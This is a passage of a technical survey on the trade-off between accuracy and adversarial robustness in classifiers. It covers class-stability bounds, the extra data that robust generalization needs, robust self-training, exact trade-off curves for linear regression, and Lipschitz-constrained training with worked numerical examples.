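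*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds adversarial loss separately for training data and new data. If f has a training loss of T and a Lipschitz constant of L, its adversarial loss on the training data for a budget ε is at most (√T + Lε)². Its adversarial loss on new data is at least σ². If σ² = 0.36, T = 0.16 and Lε = 0.1, for example, the adversarial loss is at most 0.25 on the training data but at least 0.36 on new data. A model that fits noise smoothly can therefore look more robust on its training examples than it is on new data.

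### Distance to the boundary in place of slope

Another problem with the Lipschitz constant is that it is not finite when the output is a label. The label jumps from −1 to +1 at the decision boundary, and two inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. The score has a Lipschitz constant, but rescaling the score changes that constant without changing any label.

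von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use class stability. This is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier gives a different answer. Write it as D(f).

Their law applies to a finite family of classifiers, with p now the natural logarithm of the family's size. Any network stored on a computer belongs to such a family, and p is then proportional to the number of stored bits. The inputs must again satisfy isoperimetry, p must be at least n, and the lowest standard error in the family, S*, must be at least τ. Under mild further conditions, with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most S* − τ has

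D(f) < the larger of (3K/τ)·√(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d)·log(6K/τ)),

where K is a fixed constant that they don't specify. In high dimensions, the first term usually dominates. When p is close to n, it is of order 1/√d, so a classifier that fits the noise has to lie close to its decision boundary for most inputs. A class stability that doesn't shrink with d requires p to be of order nd, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

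The proof resembles theirs but uses distance to the boundary as the smooth function. For infinite families, von Berg and colleagues replace class stability with the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. This is the average certified radius, so it cannot exceed class stability.

A limit on D(f), the average distance to the boundary, comes closer to showing real vulnerability than a limit on slope does. If D(f) is 0.02, an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.04 can change the answer on at least half the inputs. This result describes susceptibility to changed answers rather than robust error.

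Isoperimetry also restricts class stability, regardless of the number of parameters. If D(f) is 0.2, the average distance from an input to the region where the classifier gives one of the two answers must be at least 0.1. That distance is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it is rarely far from its average. The distance is zero inside the region, so with d = 3,072 and c = 1, the region contains fewer than one in two million inputs, and the classifier gives practically every new input the other answer. High class stability is therefore useful only when the data form a mixture, such as one cluster per class. Von Berg and colleagues mention that their results extend to mixtures.

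### What wider networks do in practice

Von Berg and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer until training accuracy reached at least 99%. To estimate class stability, they attacked each test image and recorded the ℓ2 size of the smallest successful change, or 2.0 if every attack failed. They repeated each experiment five times.

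On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, showed the same upward trend. However, the standard accuracy of the fully connected networks was only about 50%, so about half of the measured distances were for inputs that the networks had misclassified.

The results are consistent with the law but are a weak test of it. An eight-layer network has about 1.2 million parameters at a width of 256 and 36 million at 2,048, so the first term of the bound rises about fivefold. The bound was still rising, so the levelling off must have another cause. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the stability of the best classifier in their family.

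The amount of training also affected stability. For eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed two. When von Berg and colleagues gave every network seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. In another experiment, on normally distributed data with a large variance, stability fell again at the greatest widths.

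Even if a large family contains a robust classifier, training may never select it. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof that having enough parameters produces a smooth fit in one simplified model of neural-network training but not in another.

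## Limits set by the amount of training data

Even when a family of classifiers contains one that is both accurate and robust, finding it can take far more training examples than finding one that is only accurate. With too few examples, training for robustness can lower accuracy even if neither the data distribution nor the family makes that loss necessary.

### Errors that cancel by chance but add up under attack

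Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with means μ and −μ. Each of the d features has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The length of μ is √d, and σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). They learn a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, where the weight vector w is the average of y·x over the n training examples.

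With one example, the weight vector w is μ plus the noise in that example. The errors in the weights mostly cancel on a new input, because some raise the score and others lower it. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which makes the errors add up. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with one example most of that sum comes from noise.

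Suppose there are a million features, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, σ is ½·d^(1/4), or about 15.8, and the adversary's budget is 0.25. The one-example classifier's score for the correct class averages about 1 million, with a standard deviation of 250,000. The adversary can lower that score by about 3.2 million.

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | practically 100% |
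| 10 | practically 0 | 58% |
| 15 | practically 0 | 0.8% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.0002% |

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the number needed grows with ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. At a fixed ε, a hundred times as many features therefore require about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of 1% when the budget ε is between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

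Extra training examples are needed only against a worst-case adversary. Random changes of up to 0.25 in every feature would leave the error of the classifier trained on one example at 0.003%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, for some classes of problems, protection against all but a tiny share of changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the need

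Schmidt and colleagues also prove that every learning algorithm has an average robust error of at least about ½ when it has fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples. For this result, they draw the entries of μ from a standard normal distribution, so the learner has to infer μ from the sample.

Let m be the learner's best estimate of μ. Given the sample, a new positive example is normally distributed around m, and a new negative one around −m with the same spread. With few examples, every entry of m is small. If none exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

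An adversary with twice that budget can swap the two distributions. By the same argument as for the alternating stretches, robust accuracy then can't exceed standard error on average. A learner with too few examples faces the same trade-off as if the distribution itself forced a choice between accuracy and robustness. But here more examples remove the conflict, because the averaging classifier improves on both measures as n grows.

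The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is 1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's first task, a classifier that rounds its inputs can learn to be accurate and robust from one example. Linear classifiers can't round, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that these classifiers still need a number of examples that grows with d. A similar rounding step in the first layer of a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

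"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also reports experiments with networks trained on subsets of three image datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. This fits the paper's theory, but it shows only that robustness needs more data, not that training for robustness lowers accuracy.

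### Correct examples that make a predictor worse

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a small sample can produce this trade-off. It uses noiseless linear regression and measures standard and adversarial risk with squared loss.

In an example with three features, the label is y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and training produces the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1).

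The adversary can now add or subtract (1, 1, −1). This never changes x₁ + x₃, so the true predictor has zero standard and adversarial risk. Adding the change to the training example gives (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is still 1. To fit both examples, the third weight must be 1 and the first two must sum to 1. The smallest such weights are (½, ½, 1).

The new example has moved the first weight closer to its true value and the second further from its own. Whether this helps depends on how much the features vary. Suppose the features are independent and normal with mean zero, with variance 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. The standard risk rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5. The adversarial risk falls from 3.6 to 2.5, because the allowed changes no longer affect the output.

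The true predictor belongs to the family and is perfect on both measures. The apparent trade-off comes from the rule for choosing among the weights that fit. This rule treats all weights alike, while the standard risk penalises errors in the second weight nine times as heavily as errors in the first. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the extra example raises the standard risk here whenever the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁. If all features were independent with equal variance, fitting correctly labelled extra examples could never raise the standard risk.

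More training data also solves the problem. Three examples that point in independent directions determine all three weights, so the fit is exact with or without the perturbed examples.

### Robust self-training

Another remedy is to train on unlabelled inputs as well. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under attack, which can be checked without labels, so unlabelled inputs can help improve it.

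Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues adopted from earlier work, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary predictor on the labelled examples and use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a robust predictor on both sets.

In the linear version, the second stage considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same predictions under every allowed change to the input. Among these, it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. In the three-feature example, that means minimising w₁² + 9w₂² subject to w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 1.

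| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Fit with the perturbed example (½, ½, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never has a higher standard risk than the ordinary predictor in noiseless linear regression. This is because the method moves from the ordinary predictor to the nearest point of a flat set that contains the true predictor. The squared distance between two predictors is their average squared difference in output. By Pythagoras, the ordinary predictor's squared distance from the truth is the squared length of this move plus the squared distance that remains, here 1 = 0.9 + 0.1.

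On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested the networks with a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
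| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images also helped ordinary training, so a fair comparison includes only methods that used them. For adversarial training, the gap in standard accuracy shrank substantially, from 7.9 points to 4.6, but the remaining gap shows that the guarantee for linear regression doesn't extend to these networks.

### Exact curves for linear regression

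Part of the trade-off can remain however many training examples there are. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate both this part and the part due to limited data for linear regression with noisy labels, independent normal features of equal variance and an ℓ2 adversary.

With unlimited data, the best compromises between the two risks are all scaled-down copies of the true weights. Smaller weights predict less accurately, but they also give the adversary less to exploit. Suppose the predictable part of the label and its noise both have variance 1, and the adversary can shift the true predictor's output by 0.5. Their formulas then give:

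| Share of the true weights kept | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The last row has the lowest adversarial risk of any linear predictor. No amount of data removes this trade-off.

For finite samples, Javanmard and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d. The two risks converge to fixed values, which they find by solving an optimisation problem with five variables instead of d weights. As n/d grows, the trade-off curve from adversarial training approaches the best possible one. Simulations with 1,000 features match the predictions closely.

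With fewer examples than features, a moderate amount of adversarial training actually lowers the standard risk. For squared loss and an ℓ2 budget, it amounts to minimising the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²,

which discourages large weights and so limits how closely the predictor fits the noise. At ten examples per feature, there is little overfitting left to prevent, and the standard risk soon rises with the training budget. In this model, adversarial training costs accuracy when data are plentiful and can improve it when they are scarce.

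Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, extend the unlimited-data part to any norm and to correlated features. They ask how low the adversarial risk can be among linear predictors whose standard risk stays within a given limit. Up to a constant factor, the answer comes from minimising

excess standard risk + λL²,

where L is the predictor's Lipschitz constant. A stricter accuracy limit means a smaller λ, and λ never needs to exceed ε². The excess standard risk at λ = ε² is their "free lunch" threshold: once the limit allows that much, relaxing it further lowers the adversarial risk by at most a constant factor.

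In the example above, λ = ε² corresponds to keeping 80% of the weights and gives an adversarial risk 5% above the minimum. The true weights give a risk only 16% above the minimum, so a result that ignores constant factors can't show this trade-off. It can show much larger ones. For example, suppose there are a million independent features, each with variance one in a million, the label is the sum of 100 of them without noise, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1. The true predictor then has an adversarial risk of 1, while a predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.0001.

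### What carries over to classification

The predictor that always outputs zero does well only because the labels are numbers close to zero. By contrast, a classifier that ignores its input is wrong half the time when the two classes are equally common.

Scaling down the weights doesn't change a classifier's predictions, because the sign of w·x stays the same. Every point on the unlimited-data curve of Javanmard and colleagues therefore gives the same classifier. Error rates can trade off only if the direction of the weights changes, which can happen with correlated features or another norm.

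Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, carry out the corresponding calculation for two bell-curve classes with means μ and −μ. For features of variance 1 and an ℓ2 budget, a linear classifier with weights w has

standard accuracy = Φ(w·μ/‖w‖)

robust accuracy = Φ(w·μ/‖w‖ − ε).

The more accurate of two such classifiers is always the more robust one, whatever the sample size. With few enough examples per feature, some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Adversarial training then finds the same widest-margin direction as ordinary training and leaves standard accuracy unchanged. With more examples, adversarial training improves standard accuracy.

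An ℓ∞ budget multiplies ε in the second formula by the ratio of the weight vector's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. This ratio depends on the vector's direction, so standard and robust accuracy can conflict. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy as long as the training data are robustly separable. Once the data are no longer robustly separable, standard accuracy first rises with the training budget and then falls. As in regression, the effect of adversarial training on accuracy can change sign with the number of examples per feature, but the regression results give little indication of how large the effect would be for a classifier.

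### When robustness needs exponentially more data

In Schmidt and colleagues' bell-curve model, 20 examples were enough for a million features. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a far worse case by adapting Nakkiran's second task. In that task, a patternless rule labels each string of random bits, and one tiny extra feature reveals the label.

As before, the extra feature is enough for perfect accuracy, and a classifier given the rule can also be robust. But here the learner has to infer the rule from examples, which contain no information about strings that haven't appeared. The adversary can set the extra feature to zero, so a robust classifier can only guess on a new string.

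With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to give every learning algorithm an average robust error of at least 49%. This is because the 22 bits form about 4.2 million strings, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Nakkiran's version limited the classifier's running time, but this bound holds even with unlimited computation.

Prach and Lampert argue that CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. They split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from the most variation to the least. Leaving out the first 512 removes 98% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest reached a standard accuracy of 85%. On the same data, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified robust accuracy of only 9% for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Much of the useful information therefore lies in directions that a small perturbation can overwrite. The first 16 components contain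 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network using them alone reached only 43% on new images.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the number of training images added about five points of certified robust accuracy, which reached about 62% with the full training set. At that rate, matching the 94% standard accuracy of an ordinary network would take between six and seven more doublings, for a total of about 4 million images. The trend probably wouldn't continue, since the gains from adding generated images eventually diminished unless the network grew too. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so the network family didn't limit their robust accuracy at that sample size.

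### Whether the gap closes

One can test whether a shortage of data explains a loss of accuracy by training ordinary and robust classifiers on increasingly large samples while keeping the distribution, budget, family and training method the same. If it does, the robust classifier's standard error will approach the ordinary one's, and its robust error will approach the lowest possible. Otherwise, a gap will remain. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the gap remains at about five points when p = 0.95 and the adversary can reverse the weak features. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer also loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy on some Gaussian mixtures, even with unlimited data.

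Testing only a few sample sizes may not show whether more data closes the gap, because the gap can grow before it shrinks. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for two simple models under ℓ∞ attacks in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, in a related analysis the gap first widens and then disappears against a weak adversary but persists against a strong one.

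The source of the extra examples also matters. Generated images may follow a different distribution from real ones, so if adding them closes a gap, the cause could be that the data is easier rather than that there is more of it.

Raghunathan and colleagues ran a version of this test on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. They take this as a sign that the gap would vanish with unlimited data. A shortage of data probably explains part of the gap, but it was still shrinking at 50,000 images and could level off above zero. If it did, the next step would be to enlarge the family of classifiers and change the loss, since either could explain the rest.

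## The lowest loss under a bound on the Lipschitz constant

To see what the loss contributes on its own, we can remove the limits on the family of classifiers and on the training data. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, do this by searching over all functions with a limited slope. Their first problem is

minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over all f with Lipschitz constant at most α,

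where ℓ is a surrogate loss and E is the average over the data distribution. (Their second problem limits the loss and minimises the Lipschitz constant.) Call the lowest loss J(α).

They bound the slope to limit how much an adversary can raise the loss. If the adversary moves each input by at most ε, the average loss can rise by at most ε times α times the Lipschitz constant of ℓ.

### What the theorem assumes

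Krishnan and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The inputs and the outputs each lie in a convex set that is bounded and includes its edges.
- The data distribution is absolutely continuous, so it has a density and no single input has positive probability. Inputs can occur anywhere in their set.
- The loss is strictly convex in the prediction, and its own slope is limited. Squared loss qualifies because the outputs are bounded.

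The second assumption, taken literally, rules out classification because it also requires the labels to vary continuously. But the proof depends on the labels only through the average loss at each input, so it still works with two labels.

The Lipschitz constraint applies to every pair of inputs. Krishnan and colleagues replace it with a limit on the slope at each point, |∇f(x)| ≤ α for almost every x. The two constraints are equivalent on a convex set because the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the set, and f can't change faster than α along it. On a horseshoe-shaped set, a function could satisfy the slope limit but violate the Lipschitz constraint, because it could change slowly along the horseshoe and still have very different values at the two tips, which are close together.

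Minimizing the loss under this bound is a convex problem, because the average of two functions with slopes of at most α also has a slope of at most α, and its loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Slater's condition holds for any positive α, since a constant function has a slope of zero.

### A multiplier for every input

There is now one constraint for each input, so the Lagrange multiplier becomes a function λ(x). Krishnan and colleagues write the constraint in squared form, and the Lagrangian is

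E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[ λ(x) · ½(|∇f(x)|² − α²) ].

They prove that the problem has exactly one minimiser, with exactly one multiplier function. Together these satisfy three conditions, and any pair that satisfies them solves the problem:

- Feasibility: |∇f(x)| ≤ α and λ(x) ≥ 0 at almost every x.
- Complementary slackness: λ(x)·(|∇f(x)| − α) = 0 at almost every x. The slope equals α wherever the multiplier is positive, and the multiplier is zero wherever the slope is below α.
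- Stationarity: (1/μ)∇·(μλ∇f) = g, where μ(x) is the density of the inputs and g(x) is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction at x.

The stationarity condition is a weighted Poisson equation, which also describes the steady temperature of a heated object. In this analogy, f is the temperature and μλ is how well the material conducts heat. The data add heat where g is negative, because a higher prediction would reduce the loss there, and remove heat where g is positive. Conduction evens out the temperature, and no heat escapes at the edge of the input set.

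Where the multiplier λ is zero, the material doesn't conduct, and the equation reduces to g(x) = 0. The prediction at such an input minimises the average loss there, as it would without the constraint. For squared loss, this prediction is the average label. The constraint therefore smooths the predictions only where λ is positive, and the slope there is at its limit.

### A ramp in place of a jump

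Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the label be the sign of x, and use the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Without a constraint, the best function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. For α ≥ 1, the best function under the constraint is a clipped ramp:

f(x) = αx when |x| ≤ 1/α, and f(x) = sign(x) otherwise.

Its sign is always right, so here α affects the loss but not the standard error. The two halves of the ramp contribute equally to the loss, which is

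J(α) = ∫₀^(1/α) (1 − αx)² dx = 1/(3α).

No other function under this bound has a lower loss than the ramp. For any positive x below 1/α, let a = 1 − f(x) and b = 1 + f(−x) be the errors at x and −x. These inputs are 2x apart, so f(x) − f(−x) is at most 2αx and a + b is at least 2 − 2αx. Since a² + b² is at least (a + b)²/2, the two losses add up to at least 2(1 − αx)². The ramp has this total loss for every such pair, and it has no loss where |x| ≥ 1/α.

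The stationarity condition gives the multiplier. On the right half of the ramp, the slope is α and g(x) = 2(αx − 1). The density is constant and cancels, which leaves

α·λ′(x) = −2(1 − αx).

Beyond the ramp the slope is zero, so complementary slackness makes λ zero there. Integrating back from the end of the ramp, and doing the same on the left, gives

λ(x) = (1 − α|x|)²/α² on the ramp, and zero elsewhere.

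The multiplier is largest at x = 0 because a steeper slope there would improve the most predictions. A slightly steeper slope at any point on the right half would raise f at every point further along the ramp, bringing those predictions closer to 1. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same interpretation for constraints at individual data points in general, where the multiplier measures how sensitive the optimum is to the constraint at a point, relative to the probability of seeing that point.

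The average multiplier should also predict the slope of the loss curve. Averaging λ over the inputs gives 1/(3α³), and

J′(α) = −1/(3α²) = −α × 1/(3α³).

The extra factor of α comes from the squared constraint, because raising α by a small amount h raises the bound ½α² by about αh. At α = 2, the loss is 0.1667 and the average multiplier is 0.0417, so the predicted slope is −0.0833. Raising α to 2.1 lowers the loss by 0.0079, close to the predicted 0.0083.

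When α is below 1, the ramp never reaches −1 or 1. The constraint is active everywhere, and the loss is 1 − α + α²/3, which falls from 1 at α = 0 to ⅓ at α = 1.

### A flatter function can do worse under attack

The same example shows how little the bound on the damage reveals about the loss after an attack. An adversary who can move x by ε does the most harm by moving it towards zero and, if it is close enough, past it. As long as αε is at most 1 and the ramp ends at least ε before the edge of the data, the adversarial risk is (1 + αε)³/(3α). For ε = 0.05:

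| α | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.133 |

The attack raises the loss more when α is higher, but steeper ramps have a lower loss without an attack. The adversarial risk is lowest at α = 1/(2ε), which is 10 here. Tightening the bound on α below 10 raises the loss both with and without an attack. The general bound on the increase in loss is also loose. Squared loss has a Lipschitz constant of 4 for outputs between −1 and 1, so at α = 2 the bound allows an increase of 0.4, while the actual increase is 0.055.

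### Solving the problem on a graph

For real data nobody can write down the solution by hand, so Krishnan and colleagues replace the input space with a graph. They choose n inputs X₁, …, Xₙ as vertices, link pairs of vertices, and assign each of N labelled examples to its nearest vertex. Each vertex i has a value vᵢ, which in classification is a list of confidences, one per class. The problem becomes

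minimise (1/N) · [ sum of ℓ(vᵢ, y) over all examples, each with the value of its own vertex ]

subject to |vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ α|Xᵢ − Xⱼ| for every link.

In the Lagrangian, each link adds the term

½ λᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|vᵢ − vⱼ|² − α²|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|²),

where wᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for the link. (The paper prints α instead of α² in this term, which doesn't match its own constraint.) A primal-dual algorithm then adjusts the values and the multipliers together:

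1. Start with any values and with multipliers that are zero or positive.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian. The examples at a vertex pull its value towards their labels, and each link with a positive multiplier pulls it towards the value at the other end.
3. Using the values from before this step, raise the multiplier of every link that is too steep and lower the multiplier of every link with slope to spare, stopping at zero.
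4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

An example with two vertices shows how this works. The vertices are at −0.1 and 0.1, with one example each, labelled −1 and 1. With α = 2 and a link weight of 1, their values may differ by at most 0.4. The values start at zero, and with a step size of 0.1 the examples pull them apart to ±0.1, ±0.19 and then ±0.271. The difference now exceeds 0.4, so the link's multiplier starts to grow and eventually pulls the values back. They settle at ±0.2 with a multiplier of 2, where the pull of each example, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, equals the pull of the link, 2 × 0.4.

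Because the graph problem is convex, the algorithm converges to the optimum for suitable step sizes. Krishnan and colleagues also argue that the graph solution approaches the solution over all functions as n and N grow, but they leave the size of the error at finite n and N to later work.

The guarantee for the finished classifier is weaker than the one for the graph. In the experiments, only nearby vertices have links, so the values at two unlinked vertices can differ by up to α times the length of the shortest path between them, which may be much longer than the direct distance. A new input also takes the value of its nearest vertex, so the output jumps wherever the nearest vertex changes to one with a different value, and its Lipschitz constant isn't finite. One could avoid both problems by enforcing the constraint on all pairs of vertices and then interpolating between their values.

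### Squares and handwritten digits

Krishnan and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 10,000 points in a square, labelled in a chessboard pattern. The classifier's confidence rose with α and then levelled off. In a run with 500 vertices, they also moved each test point by 0.05 at right angles to the nearest cell boundary. The largest change in confidence grew with α up to about 18. As with the ramp, no finite α brings the loss to zero, because cells with different labels touch.

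For MNIST, they grouped the images into 5,000 clusters, used the cluster centres as vertices and linked each centre to its five nearest neighbours. As α rose, accuracy and confidence on test images increased and test loss fell, but perturbations also changed the confidence more. The constraint was active only below α = 175. Above that value, all the multipliers are zero by complementary slackness, and each vertex takes the value that best fits its own examples.

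They also fixed α at 300 and varied the number of vertices. More vertices raised accuracy and lowered the loss, while confidence hardly changed. With 5,000 vertices, the constraint is inactive at α = 300, so the classifier does no smoothing.

The figure of 175 is hard to compare with other Lipschitz constants because Krishnan and colleagues don't specify the scale they used. It probably wasn't based on pixel values from 0 to 1. Two lists of probabilities differ by at most √2, so a link can have a slope of 175 only if its ends are within about 0.008 of each other. With pixel values from 0 to 1, even the closest MNIST images of different digits in Yang and colleagues' measurements were much further apart than that, although cluster centres can be closer together than images.

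The experiment also doesn't measure robust error. It measures how much a perturbation changes the confidence, and a large change in confidence may not change the label. Scaling up the method could be difficult too. One of the paper's peer reviewers warned that the number of vertices may have to grow exponentially with the dimension (NeurIPS, 2020). A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 10⁷⁸⁴ in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Real digits fill only a tiny part of that space, so the method may need far fewer vertices, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

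### What convexity leaves open for neural networks

Every neural network with a Lipschitz constant of at most α is one of the functions in the original problem, so its average loss on the data distribution can't be below J(α). Training may not get close to J(α), because it adjusts the network's weights and the problem isn't convex in the weights.

The loss isn't always convex in a network's weights, as the two-weight network f(x) = abx shows. The weights a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give f(x) = x, but the point halfway between them, a = b = 0, gives f(x) = 0, which can have a higher loss. The set of permitted weights isn't convex either. If the bound on the Lipschitz constant is α = 1, the pairs (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both meet it with a slope of 1, but their midpoint exceeds it with a slope of about 4.5. Satisfying the optimality conditions therefore doesn't prove that a network has the lowest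 loss.

The multipliers also become less reliable. For networks, the Lagrangian's minimum can be below the lowest constrained loss even at the best multipliers, and the difference is the duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) bounds this gap, for a broad class of constrained learning problems, by

(1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν,

where M is the Lipschitz constant of the losses and ν measures how closely the networks can approximate a richer set of functions. A more flexible network thus has a smaller gap. But a slope constraint needs a stronger kind of approximation, because a function can stay close to a ramp and still have steep ripples. Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, who limit the loss and minimise the slope, therefore assume that the networks can match slopes as well as values. Boero and colleagues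 prove that some minimiser of the Lagrangian nearly solves the constrained problem, but the optimiser might find a different one.

Another way to close the duality gap doesn't work for slope constraints. According to *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026), duality can hold even with non-convex losses if no single input has positive probability and the family of functions is decomposable. A family is decomposable if using one of its functions on part of the input space and another on the rest always gives a function in the family. Functions with a limited slope don't form such a family, because joining two of them usually creates a jump.

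It is also hard to tell whether a network meets the constraint. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three layers, even approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), designers who bound each layer separately most often limit every layer's constant to at most 1, which ensures that the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

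This guarantees the bound but rules out some functions that satisfy it. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) gives the absolute value as an example for networks built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual construction is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Each of its two layers has an ℓ2 constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the absolute value itself has a constant of 1. Scaling both layers down to 1 produces |x|/2. The clipped ramp doesn't have this problem, because

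f(x) = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − αx)) − 1

has layer constants of α, 1 and 1.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) traces the problem to ReLU, which can shrink gradients as they pass through a layer. The paper replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups and so preserves the length of every gradient. A network with GroupSort can compute |x| exactly while every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2.

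*LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant to billions of parameters and reports certified robust accuracy on ImageNet that is 8% higher than in earlier work at a budget of 1 and 3% higher at 36/255. Performance improved with both depth and width, so the earlier networks were limited partly by their size. But without an estimate of J(α) for ImageNet, nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the Lipschitz bound and how much from the architecture, the training data or the optimiser.

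## The smallest Lipschitz constant under a limit on the loss

Krishnan and colleagues also turn the problem round. They fix a limit t on the average loss and look for the flattest function that meets it:

minimise the Lipschitz constant of f over all f with E[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ t.

α*(t) denotes the smallest possible constant. They argue that lowering t raises α*(t) in all practically useful cases, and call this a fundamental trade-off between performance and robustness. The relation between loss and slope can be proved in a few lines, but it holds for almost any data, including data on which accuracy and robustness don't conflict.

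The limit on the loss is J(α) plus a positive margin, where J(α) is the lowest loss under a Lipschitz bound α. The margin guarantees that some function has a loss strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition for this problem.

### Replacing the steepest slope with an average

The Lipschitz constant depends only on where f is steepest. Small changes to f anywhere else leave it the same, which gives an algorithm little to work with. Krishnan and colleagues therefore minimise the p-norm of the gradient,

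(E[ |∇f(x)|^p ])^(1/p),

and let p grow. Suppose a function has a slope of 1 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half. Its p-norm is 1.58 for p = 2, 1.87 for p = 10 and 1.99 for p = 100, so a large p gives nearly all the weight to the steepest places.

For each p, the Lagrangian is

(1/p)·E[ |∇f(x)|^p ] + λ·(E[ℓ(f(x), y)] − t).

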